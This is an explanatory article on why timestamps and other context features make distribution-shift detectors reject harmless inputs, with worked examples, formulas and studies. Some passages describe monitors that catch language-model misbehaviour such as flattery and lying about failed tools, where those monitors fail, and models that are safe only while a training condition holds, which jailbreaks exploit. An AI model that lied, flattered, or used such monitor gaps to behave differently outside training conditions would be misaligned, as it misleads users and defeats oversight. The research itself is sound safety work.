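# Why timestamps and other context features make shift detectors reject harmless inputs, and how to prevent it

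## What shift detectors do and why an ordinary date can trigger one

A shift detector compares the inputs a machine-learning model receives with the model's training data and flags those that look unfamiliar. Suppose a wildlife camera runs a detector beside a model trained on images from both day and night. Every evening the newest images turn dark and the detector raises an alarm, although the model identifies animals at night as well as it always has. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) introduces the problem with a similar case. The night images do differ from a training set that also includes daytime images, but an alarm about that difference is of no use to the camera's owner. An owl in a daytime batch would justify an alarm, but a night batch may be normal even if it contains only wolves and owls.

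People run shift detectors because most models produce an answer for any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which will label a user's selfie as some food unless something rejects the image first. Similarly, a self-driving car in an unfamiliar scene should warn the driver and hand over control. Safety engineers specify in advance the conditions under which they can vouch for a system, called its "operational design domain", and use a detector to signal when the system has left them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign.

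Language models also need shift detectors. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined them with a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation with a language model is safe. The guard model alone caught an average of 38.8% of bad conversations across eight sets, seven of which showed kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. Adding two detectors raised this to 45.7%, at the same rate of false alarms on familiar, safe conversations. The gain is uneven (the best combination still caught under 3% of lies about failed or missing software tools), but large enough that switching the detector off is a poor way to deal with its false alarms.

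### One input or a whole batch

Some detectors score each input separately, which the literature usually calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is OOD if it is unlike those the reference distribution produces, by the detector's own measure of similarity. Other detectors, called drift detectors, test a batch of inputs, such as the last hour's images. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a library that offers both kinds, recommends running them together, because a handful of strange images may barely change the average of a large batch. A batch test can also catch changes too small to stand out in any single image, such as those caused by a lens that fogs slowly.

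A false alarm from a single-input detector may leave a user without an answer, while one from a batch detector sends an engineer an unnecessary alert.

### From reference data to action

Both follow the same steps. The builder chooses reference data, usually from training, to define what counts as familiar. The detector then gives each new input or batch a score, which is higher the more it differs from those data. The builder sets a threshold, and any input or batch that scores above it triggers an action.

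The threshold normally comes from a chosen false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues scored 2,160 safe conversations of the same kind as their training data and set the threshold so that only 1% of them, about 22, scored above it. When a conversation exceeds the threshold, they suggest blocking the response or reporting the conversation for review. A system can also defer to a person, as the self-driving car does. After a batch alarm, teams investigate, repair the data pipeline or retrain the model, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

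The 1% false-alarm rate holds only for inputs like those used to set it. It doesn't apply to safe conversations in another language, and when Feng and colleagues tried Swahili translations, one of their detectors flagged nearly all of them. Cobb and Van Looveren found the same weakness in simulations of batch tests. They drew data whose average depended on a context variable, kept that relationship fixed, and let the new batches cover a slightly narrower range of contexts than the reference data did. Conventional tests then missed their stated false-alarm rate by a wide margin.

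### How the scores work

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the mean of the reference data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that represents the input $x$, $\mu$ is their mean over the reference data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The numbers may be raw fields from a record or the internal activations of a neural network. If they vary independently, $D^2$ is the sum of their squared distances from their means, with each distance measured in standard deviations.

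A later date can raise this score even when nothing else in the input changes. Suppose a loan model has eleven such fields, including the application date, and the dates in the reference data have a standard deviation of 30 days. An application whose every field lies one standard deviation from the mean scores $\sqrt{11}$, about 3.3. If the same application arrives 300 days after the mean date, the date alone contributes $10^2=100$, raising the score to $\sqrt{110}$, about 10.5. The applicant is the same and the date is correct, yet the score would be higher still a day later. The formula doesn't account for the date being irrelevant to whether someone repays a loan.

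Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection in real image models. They took the internal features of four networks and kept only the directions that best separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked for one set of images made detection worse on others. A builder who does not yet know what will go wrong therefore cannot choose features this way.

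Perplexity plays the corresponding part for text. It measures how improbable a language model finds a passage of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues built a detector from this measure by training a language model further on safe conversations, so that high perplexity would indicate unfamiliar text. They found that the score worked when many tokens were surprising, as in gushing flattery, and failed when only a few were. Because the score is an average over tokens, one odd date in a long conversation should barely raise it, while a strange format that runs through the whole text could raise it a good deal.

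For batches the standard tool is the two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It starts from some measure $T$ of the gap between the reference data and the new batch. For a single feature that might be the largest vertical distance between their two cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test); for images or text it is often the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar items are within each set and across the two. The test then computes

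$$p=\Pr\left(T\ge t_{\text{observed}}\mid \text{both sets come from one distribution}\right)$$

One way to get $p$ is to pool the two sets, randomly split the items into two sets again many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original one. If $p$ falls below a chosen level, often 0.05, the detector flags the batch.

A small $p$ means that the difference is probably real, but it can still be tiny. With enough data, almost any difference becomes detectable. One of DataEval's detectors caps the sample size in its formula at 75 because large batches would otherwise trigger it over trivial changes.

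### Different, or badly handled

A context feature is a property of the circumstances an input came from, such as its date, time of day, device, language or file format. In the wildlife camera example, the context feature is the hour. A spurious feature distinguishes the datasets at hand but has no bearing on whether the model's output is right or safe. If all the reference photographs of dogs have grass in the background and the new ones have pavement, the background distinguishes the two collections but has nothing to do with dogs. A context feature need not be spurious. The hour, for example, matters a great deal for a camera that can't take usable pictures in the dark.

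Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the right answer for each input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has only seen dogs on grass and is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right answer is still "dog". Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of things the model was never taught to handle. The paper's example is a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs, where neither available answer is right. Yang and colleagues note that most work on detection has concentrated on semantic shift and left covariate shift to people who study how well models generalise. Researchers dispute where a detector's job should end.

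Harmless shift is a change in the inputs that does not make the model's outputs worse or unsafe. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harmful shift as a change that pushes the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. Covariate shift can be harmless or harmful. Nightfall, for example, is harmless for a camera model trained on night images. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model trained only on daytime images and then used at night. This is also covariate shift, and the model may well fail.

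An input can differ from the reference data even when the model will probably handle it well, so difference and likely error need separate evidence. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened small photographs step by step, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the first step, the photographs already look different, but the classifier still gets about four in five right, so a detector that rejected them all would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one it stopped.

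They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that always tells familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on 27 collections of unfamiliar images and two networks. Where the images had changed in brightness, blur or resolution, the detector rejected a substantial share of those that the networks had classified correctly. It also missed some of the networks' mistakes, because networks misclassify familiar-looking images too. Even in the tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the mistakes. Rejecting an image from a class the model does not know is always right, since no correct answer is available. Over-rejection is therefore mainly a problem of covariate shift, and a better OOD detector does not fix it.

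Monitoring something closer to the model's performance does not by itself prevent alarms over harmless changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor for calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens, and notes that the monitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

Over-rejection happens when a system treats any difference from the reference data as a sign of a problem. It then flags or refuses harmless inputs far more often than its nominal false-alarm rate implies. The wildlife camera's detector measures the darkness correctly, but the mistake is in the rule that calls the owner whenever an image is darker than the reference data.

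### What over-rejection costs

The most direct harm from rejecting valid inputs is lost service. Guérin and colleagues describe this as lower availability, meaning the system is less ready to deliver a correct result. Machine-learning engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) also described teams that kept extra model versions and simple rules in reserve because of false alerts. These teams lost accuracy when they switched to a backup, because the simpler baseline models could give worse predictions.

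Alerts also take up reviewers' attention. A service that handles 100,000 conversations a day and flags 1% of them gives its reviewers 1,000 to read, even before a change of context increases the number. The interviewees complained most often about false alerts, which fired while the model was performing adequately. One spoke of people "getting bombed with these alerts", and another said that colleagues dreaded their turn on call. Some teams silenced alerts and so risked missing a real drop in performance. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, lists muting alerts among the bad habits observed.

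It is hard to say how often this happens across the industry, because few monitoring methods have been tested in live use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool and found only nine that evaluated it in live use. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran common detectors for 30 simulated days on census records with no shift. One popular measure, the population stability index, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. This was a small experiment on one dataset, and the alarms came from sampling noise, which shrinks as batches grow. When a detector reacts to context, larger batches make false alarms more likely, because they make a harmless difference easier to detect.

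Cobb and Van Looveren observe that the usual response to these false alarms is to make the detector less sensitive, which also hides the changes that matter. Singh reports the same trade-off, but the paper's table shows identical false-alarm counts with and without the stricter threshold, so it is weak support. Suppose the camera's batches score around 3 on an ordinary afternoon, 10 after dark and 6 when the lens cracks. A threshold of 4 catches the crack but also alerts the owner every night. Raising it to 11 stops the nightly alerts, but the detector then misses the crack.

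## How a timestamp comes to dominate a detector's score

A higher threshold helps even less when the scores of harmless inputs keep rising, as they do when a detector uses the date. The loan model, now with a whole population of applicants, can show how quickly this happens. Its detector uses the application date and 20 relevant features, such as income and existing debt. The relevant features are independent, normally distributed and standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reference data are one year of applications, spread evenly from day 0 to day 365. Later applicants differ from earlier ones only in their application date, so every extra alarm is false.

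### The date's share of the distance

Even when fields vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum, taken over directions in the data instead of single fields. Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2024), in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*, give a form equivalent to

$$D^2(x)=\sum_{i}\frac{\langle x-\mu,\,e_i\rangle^2}{\lambda_i}$$

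Each $e_i$ is a direction in the data and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference data along it. In the loan example the directions are simply the 21 fields. The date has a mean of 182.5 and a standard deviation of $365/\sqrt{12}$, or about 105.4 days, so an application on day $t$ has this much added to its squared distance:

$$\left(\frac{t-182.5}{105.4}\right)^2$$

During the reference year, the timestamp never adds more than 3 to the score, while the relevant features together add 20 on average. A threshold of 38.7 flags 1% of that year's applications.

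On day 730, a year after the reference data end, the date is 5.2 standard deviations from its mean and adds 27 to the score. An application is then flagged if its other 20 features add more than 11.7 combined, as they do for about 93% of harmless applications. The table gives the same calculation for other days, and for a detector with 200 relevant features, whose threshold of 250.5 also flags 1% of the reference year.

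| Day | Date's distance from its mean, in standard deviations | Added to the squared distance | Harmless inputs flagged, 20 relevant features | Harmless inputs flagged, 200 relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2% | 1% |
| 550 | 3.5 | 12.2 | 15% | 3% |
| 650 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 52% | 7% |
| 730 | 5.2 | 27.0 | 93% | 12% |
| 1,095 | 8.7 | 75.0 | 100% | 89% |

On the day the reference data end, the smaller detector flags about 2% of applications. The rate is little changed a month later, so someone who checks the detector soon after launch will probably see nothing wrong. The rate then climbs faster and faster, because the date's contribution to the score grows with the square of the elapsed time. From day 838 that contribution alone exceeds the threshold, and the detector flags even an applicant who is exactly average in every relevant respect. Doubling the threshold would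 only delay this until about day 1,110.

Recording the date in seconds or years instead of days doesn't change the distance, because the distance stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the data. Zozoulenko and colleagues prove this invariance in a more general setting.

With 200 relevant features, the date has less effect on whether an application is flagged, which is often called dilution. The relevant features add 200 to the score on average, and the standard deviation of their total across applicants rises from about 6 to 20, so an extra 27 from the date is less noticeable. But dilution only delays the failure, and by day 1,095 the larger detector also flags nearly nine in ten harmless applications.

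Adding features to dilute the date's effect also makes the detector less sensitive to real faults in other features. If a broken data feed pushed one relevant feature 5.2 standard deviations from its mean, the larger detector would miss most of the affected applications, just as it passes most of those from day 730. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) reports simulations in which irrelevant variables in the sum hid the effect of the anomalous ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found the same problem in the internal features of an image model. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed along the 120 directions of greatest variance, but they looked alike along the many remaining directions, which contributed enough to the total to hide the difference.

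### Fields that never changed

A date that ranges over a year has a sizeable variance, but many context fields don't vary at all in the reference data. If every reference application arrived in 2025, the year field has zero variance, and so does the software version if the company never updated its form. The formula then divides by zero. *Anomaly detection on streamed data* (Cochrane, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) defines the distance as infinite for any input that departs from the reference data in a direction where that data has no variance, so the first application of 2026 would have an infinite distance.

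A field that is almost constant has a similar effect on the score. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 reference records came from the old version of the form, coded 0, and one came from the new version, coded 1. The field's variance is about 0.0001, so it adds about 9,999 to the squared distance of every later record from the new version.

To avoid the division by zero, software often adds a regularisation constant $c$ to the variance of every field before dividing. *XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) does this by replacing $\Sigma$ in the Mahalanobis formula with $\Sigma+cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

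If a field was constant in the reference data and a new input differs from it by $\delta$, the field adds $\delta^2/c$ to the squared distance. The size of the alarm then depends on a number that the builder may have chosen only to make the matrix invertible. Take the 20 relevant loan features and a year field that moves from 2025 to 2026, so that $\delta=1$. With $c=0.000001$ the new year adds a million, against a threshold of about 38. With $c=0.01$ it adds 100, and the detector still flags everything. At $c=0.1$ it flags about 15% of harmless applications, and at $c=1$ fewer than 2%. (The threshold falls as $c$ rises, because the constant shrinks the contributions of the relevant features as well.)

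With a constant, the score depends on the units of each feature. When a form's build number goes from 4100 to 4200, the change of 100 adds 10,000 to the score even with $c=1$. Berglind and colleagues standardise their features first so that the constant has a consistent effect, but a field with no variance can't be standardised in the ordinary way because that also means dividing by zero.

People usually choose the constant for reasons unrelated to whether a new software version should cause an alarm. Berglind and colleagues tried a wide range of values for image classifiers and found that 10 worked well throughout. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compares several corrections to the covariance matrix, which help most when there are few examples to estimate it from.

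A builder can't simply make $c$ very large either, because the distance then becomes roughly proportional to ordinary straight-line distance and no longer accounts for how the reference data vary. This can throw away useful information, since real problems sometimes appear in directions with little variance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) attributes much of Mahalanobis distance's success on images to such directions. In the medical images studied in *MaRS* (2026), the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, relative to normal variation, was 1.64 times larger along low-variance directions than along high-variance ones.

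By contrast, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) argue in *ReMaD* that a large pretrained model has many features that a new task leaves unused, and that Mahalanobis distance magnifies the noise in them. When they dropped the directions of lowest variance, average detection was better than with either ordinary Mahalanobis distance or straight-line distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both findings can hold because models differ in where the useful signal lies. Variance alone isn't enough to tell whether a constant field is a software version or a safety reading that should stay constant.

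### Ten records are enough for a batch test

Batch detectors react to a date even faster, because the dates in the reference data and the dates in a later batch do not overlap at all. Take five old applications and five new ones and run a permutation test on the difference between their average dates. There are 252 ways to divide ten records into two groups of five. The real division, with every early date on one side and every late date on the other, produces the largest possible difference. Only one other division matches it, the same one with the groups swapped. So the two-sided p-value is

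$$p=\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{2}{252}\approx 0.008$$

This is well below the usual 0.05. Four records against four would already do, with a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

Many detectors test each feature separately and lower the significance level to allow for the number of tests. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton) divides the level by the number of features, which is the Bonferroni correction, and flags the batch if any feature's p-value falls below the result. With 21 features, the level drops from 0.05 to about 0.0024. The date alone can then trigger a flag with six records on each side, but no longer with five. With 201 features, it takes eight. Diluting the date among other features therefore gives almost no protection, because ten times as many features raise the requirement by only two records on each side.

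Some detectors train a classifier to tell old data from new and raise an alarm if it succeeds. If the date is among its inputs, the classifier needs to learn nothing else. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a detector of this kind for robots. It pairs each new observation with an old one, and a neural network guesses which is more recent. After $n$ pairs with $S_n$ correct guesses, the detector computes

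$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e\right)^n}$$

and raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches 100. If the guesses are no better than coin flips, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%. Their robots worked from camera images, but suppose the input included a readable date. Every guess would be right, $M_n$ would grow by a factor of about 1.46 each time, and the alarm would come at the thirteenth observation. The 1% guarantee would not have been broken. It applies only when old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and records with dates that only increase can never meet that condition.

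### Data that contain the time always drift

These examples have a common mathematical cause. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, treat each record as a pair: the data $X$ and the time $T$ at which they arrived. If nothing is changing, knowing when a record arrived gives no information about what it contains. They prove that data have drift, in the sense that no single unchanging distribution could have produced them, exactly when $X$ and $T$ are statistically dependent. Independence would require

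$$\Pr(T\in W,\;X\in A)=\Pr(T\in W)\,\Pr(X\in A)$$

for every period $W$ and every set of possible records $A$.

Now let $X$ include the date, let $W$ be the first half of the year, and let $A$ be all records dated in that half. Each has a probability of one half, so the product of their probabilities is one quarter. But they are the same event, so the probability of both together is one half. The equation therefore fails, as it does for any data that include their own timestamps, however stable everything else is. One of the detectors in Hinder and colleagues' paper attaches an arrival time to each record and tests whether data and time are independent, so if the record already contains its date, the test compares the date with itself.

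*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, so covariate shift counts whether or not it does any harm. By this definition, an alarm about a harmless shift is correct, and a better detector would raise it sooner. A detector without access to the right answers can detect changes in $P(X)$ but not in $P(Y\mid X)$, as *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) points out.

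Alarms over harmless drift can still be useful. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish keeping a model accurate from monitoring a system such as a factory line, where an operator may want to know about any change in the process or its sensors. They argue that monitoring a model's errors is generally unsuitable for the second job because it misses changes that don't affect those errors. This is a good reason to monitor the inputs, but it doesn't justify including the date, because operators already know the date will change and learn nothing from an alarm about it.

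### What remains after someone deletes the date

Deleting the date column removes a feature that is certain to drift, but it often leaves other fields that reveal when a record was made. For example, if a company issues customer numbers in order and at a steady rate, the number is the date in other units. Changing units doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, so the customer number adds the same 27 on day 730 as the date would.

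Keeping both the date and the customer number can be much worse. Suppose that in the reference year, the customer number predicts the application day with a standard deviation of one day. Then sign-ups double in the second year. By day 730 the company has reached the number that the old rate would have produced on day 1,095, a discrepancy of 365 standard deviations. This adds $365^2$, or about 133,000, to the squared distance, on top of the date's 27. Each field is plausible by itself, but the gap between them hardly varied in the reference data, which makes it another nearly constant direction.

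File formats and software versions behave like the constant fields above, staying the same for months and then changing for everyone within a few weeks. Physical devices change more gradually. Hinder and colleagues mention ageing sensors and seasonal changes as common causes of data drift. An ageing lens might make every picture slightly softer long before the animals become unrecognisable.

Prices also vary with the date, but only weakly. If loan amounts have a standard deviation equal to 40% of their mean and inflation raises them by 3% in a year, a typical amount moves by 0.075 standard deviations. That adds less than 0.01 to its squared distance, so a single-input detector won't pick up the change. A batch test can detect it if the batches are large enough; with about 1,400 records in each set, a standard comparison of averages at the 0.05 level would do so roughly half the time.

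Text can reveal its date by mentioning a new prime minister, a product released last month or a recent storm. A language model trained earlier may assign these names low probability, which raises perplexity slightly even when the request is routine. Deleting the names is hardly an option, because the user may be asking about them.

Batch tests can also detect differences that no field records. Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found a difference between its training and test images, which had been assumed to be a random split. Many of the images that stood out were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set, and comparing the sixes directly gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. By the researchers' own check, the difference was harmless. In another dataset, the reference photographs showed one side of each object and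 the new photographs showed the other. The tests detected this difference too, although the classifier remained accurate. Neither case involved time, but if a slight lean in one digit is enough to separate two sets of images, data without a date column may still contain traces of the date.

### Why the usual calibration misses the fault

Builders normally check a threshold on data that the detector hasn't seen, often chosen at random from the same collection. Cochrane and colleagues, for example, split their reference collection randomly into two halves and set the threshold by how far the records in one half lie from the other. This is a sensible way to measure how much ordinary records differ, but it guarantees that both halves come from the same period.

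In the loan example, suppose the builder holds back 10,000 applications chosen at random from the reference year. The detector flags about 100 of them, as intended. If 10,000 equally harmless applications arrive on day 730, it flags about 9,300. Holding back a million would not have helped, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate for the reference year. The only sign of the fault within that year is a small difference in the rate, from about 0.7% in the middle of the year to 1.7% at either end, which is lost when the builder calculates a single overall rate.

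*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured a related mistake in tests of image detectors. Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar images, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same dataset. When Lee and Kang instead used a dataset the detector had never seen, the score of a simple detector that read all of a network's final features fell from 98.9 to 91.7 on one benchmark and from 94.5 to 74.7 on another (guessing scores 50). The detector had largely learned to recognise a particular dataset. The paper was concerned with missed unfamiliar images rather than false alarms, but testing on held-out data fails in both cases because random halves of a dataset share its peculiarities, just as random halves of a year's records share the year.

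Held-out data cannot reveal this fault when a field is constant. If every record has the same software version, that field adds zero to every held-out score, whatever the regularisation constant. A detector with $c=0.000001$ and one with $c=1$ can both have a false-alarm rate of 1% on these data. After the next software update, the first flags every application, while the second flags fewer than 2%. To tell them apart before the update, the builder needs harmless records from outside the reference period, or copies of existing records with only the version changed.

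## Deciding which changes should raise an alarm

Calling a record with a new software version harmless assumes that the version doesn't matter. The builder can't check this assumption from the reference data alone. If every reference record came from version 4.1 of a form, the data are equally consistent with the model working on all versions and with it working only on version 4.1. The builder has to use other knowledge to decide whether the version matters before choosing a remedy, because ignoring a feature that does matter will hide real failures.

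### Why past data cannot make the choice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. Past observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules disagree about any emerald first examined after that date.

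The loan model raises the same problem. Suppose it made good predictions throughout the reference year. Every application from that year is consistent with a model that is reliable on any date, but also with one that becomes unreliable after day 365. A builder who leaves the date out of the detector assumes that the model will stay reliable, and the reference year's data can't confirm that assumption.

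Goodman argued that how complicated a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to state it, so we can't dismiss the rule with a date in it as more complicated and therefore less likely. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, meaning blue if someone examines the object before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen after it", so to them green would be the complicated colour.

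Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how little the data settle by counting the rules that fit. Take a rule that assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number from 0 to 18, and suppose that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do with 0? Most people would guess 0. But the rule

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

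also fits all three examples, and it turns 0 into 9. Altogether $19^{16}$ rules fit, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them give each possible answer for 0. In general, with $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible answers and $m$ observed examples, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the data, and they split evenly over the answers to any new input. Someone who started out thinking every rule equally likely would learn nothing about the next case from the examples.

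Even if dates never mattered in a builder's earlier projects, that experience helps only if the builder already assumes that new projects will resemble old ones. The same count applies with each past project as one observation, because equally many patterns fit the record of past projects for every possible outcome of the next one.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to AI safety by coining the word "saferous", which means safe while some condition $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. If $E$ held throughout training, the safe responses a model was trained on were also saferous, and the model may become dangerous once $E$ stops holding. The condition could be a date, or that every conversation is in English. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

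This is a serious argument against ignoring context, because any feature that stayed constant in training could turn out to be $E$. But it doesn't justify flagging every new feature. Every input is new in some way, if only in its arrival time, so a detector that treated every novelty as a possible $E$ would flag everything. The builder therefore has to choose which conditions to take seriously.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a principled way to choose, based on Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. In their version, the programs can also use any information the learner already has. A rule that changes on day 366 needs extra code to pick out that day, so it gets less weight than a rule that never changes, unless the learner already has information that singles out day 366, such as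 a new lending law. They prove that no other predictor can do much better without extra information about the data. But they can't guarantee that the method's predictions will be right, and no computer can run it exactly.

Not everyone accepts that such a method escapes the problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts it with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, which holds that past data justify a prediction only relative to starting assumptions, and that no set of assumptions is universal. He adds that this view is itself disputed. Either way, the practical advice for someone building a detector is much the same, which is to use relevant background knowledge and state it openly.

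Ebtekar and colleagues also show how to tell when a better algorithm won't help. For example, image classifiers often distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal learner would make the same mistake from the same photographs, the problem is the training data. Someone then has to work out how people know that the background is irrelevant, and give the learner that knowledge. For the loan detector, that knowledge might be a note from a lending expert that the application date has no bearing on repayment.

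A system can be cautious about unfamiliar events without stopping at every one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent that can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the worst possible outcome from then on, so it hands control to a mentor when its prospects look bad enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it does this for safety reasons only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The proof concerns a theoretical agent, so it gives no false-alarm rate for a real detector.

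### Should a detector flag covariate shift?

Researchers broadly agree that a detector should flag an object from a class the model has never learned. They disagree about whether it should flag covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same.

One argument for leaving covariate shift to the model is that users want the model to work on shifted inputs. A hospital that buys a scan reader wants it to read scans from a new machine, and gains little from a message that the machine is new. Li and colleagues add that engineers build image models so that their predictions stay the same when an object moves across the picture, and train them on altered copies of images for the same reason. A detector that looks for covariate shift in those predictions is therefore looking for signs that the engineers tried to remove.

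Training a model to notice unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at handling them. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a method that trains a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of their collections of new classes. But on familiar classes under changed conditions, the model's accuracy was more than 10% lower than a normally trained model's. On this view, it is better to make the model robust and have a detector flag only inputs for which no correct answer is available.

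The case for flagging covariate shift is that we can't rely on a model's robustness until someone has tested it. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, point out that an X-ray of unusual brightness may mean the machine needs adjusting, so an alarm is useful even if the model can cope with the image. They also describe a model that diagnoses patients from clinical notes written in 2021. As doctors adopt new terms and change how they write, the model may get gradually worse for a long time before anyone notices. They accept that generalisation may be the better aim for less critical uses in less controlled settings, such as an online image classifier.

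Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, discuss photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain ink marks or a colour chart beside the lesion. These objects don't change whether the lesion is malignant, so this is covariate shift, but the researchers report that they make a classifier less reliable. The file's metadata doesn't reveal them, so a detector has to find them in the image. The classifier's confidence may not reveal them either, because earlier work cited in the paper found that predictions on such images can be as confident as those on ordinary ones.

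They trained classifiers on about 25,000 images without ink or colour charts, then tested detectors on 2,358 images with ink and 8,964 with colour charts. Across these and other tests, they compared 40 detection methods. Most did better when the added object resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on. Mahalanobis distance, for example, scored 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink, because red is closer to the colour of a lesion. They also recoloured the charts digitally to check that the effect came from colour and not from some other difference between the images.

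Their explanation is that changes in ink colour lie mostly along directions in which the classifier's features already vary a great deal, and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions. The timestamp problem comes from the same weighting, which can exaggerate a change in a nearly constant field and understate a black ink mark. The study gives a good reason to want an alarm for ink, but it also shows that a standard detector won't necessarily raise one, because detection depends partly on the colour of the pen.

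### Do standard detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think that both sides expect too much of standard detectors. A builder wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but standard detectors don't measure that. Detectors based on a network's features measure whether those features are far from the ones seen in training, and detectors based on the network's predictions measure whether its choice among labels is uncertain.

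The difference appears even in simple cases. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (53.7, against 50 for guessing). Uncertainty also misleads in the other direction, because a familiar photograph that contains several objects can leave the network uncertain of the label.

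Modelling the data more accurately doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues write the quantity that a detector should estimate as

$$\Pr(\text{OOD}\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the input is, and $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$ is how common it would be among the inputs the detector is meant to catch. Most detectors estimate only something like $p(x)$. In one of their examples, familiar numbers cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2. The distribution that best fits the familiar numbers is centred at 0, but one centred far to the left of 0 detects the unfamiliar numbers better, because it assigns lower probability to larger numbers and the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

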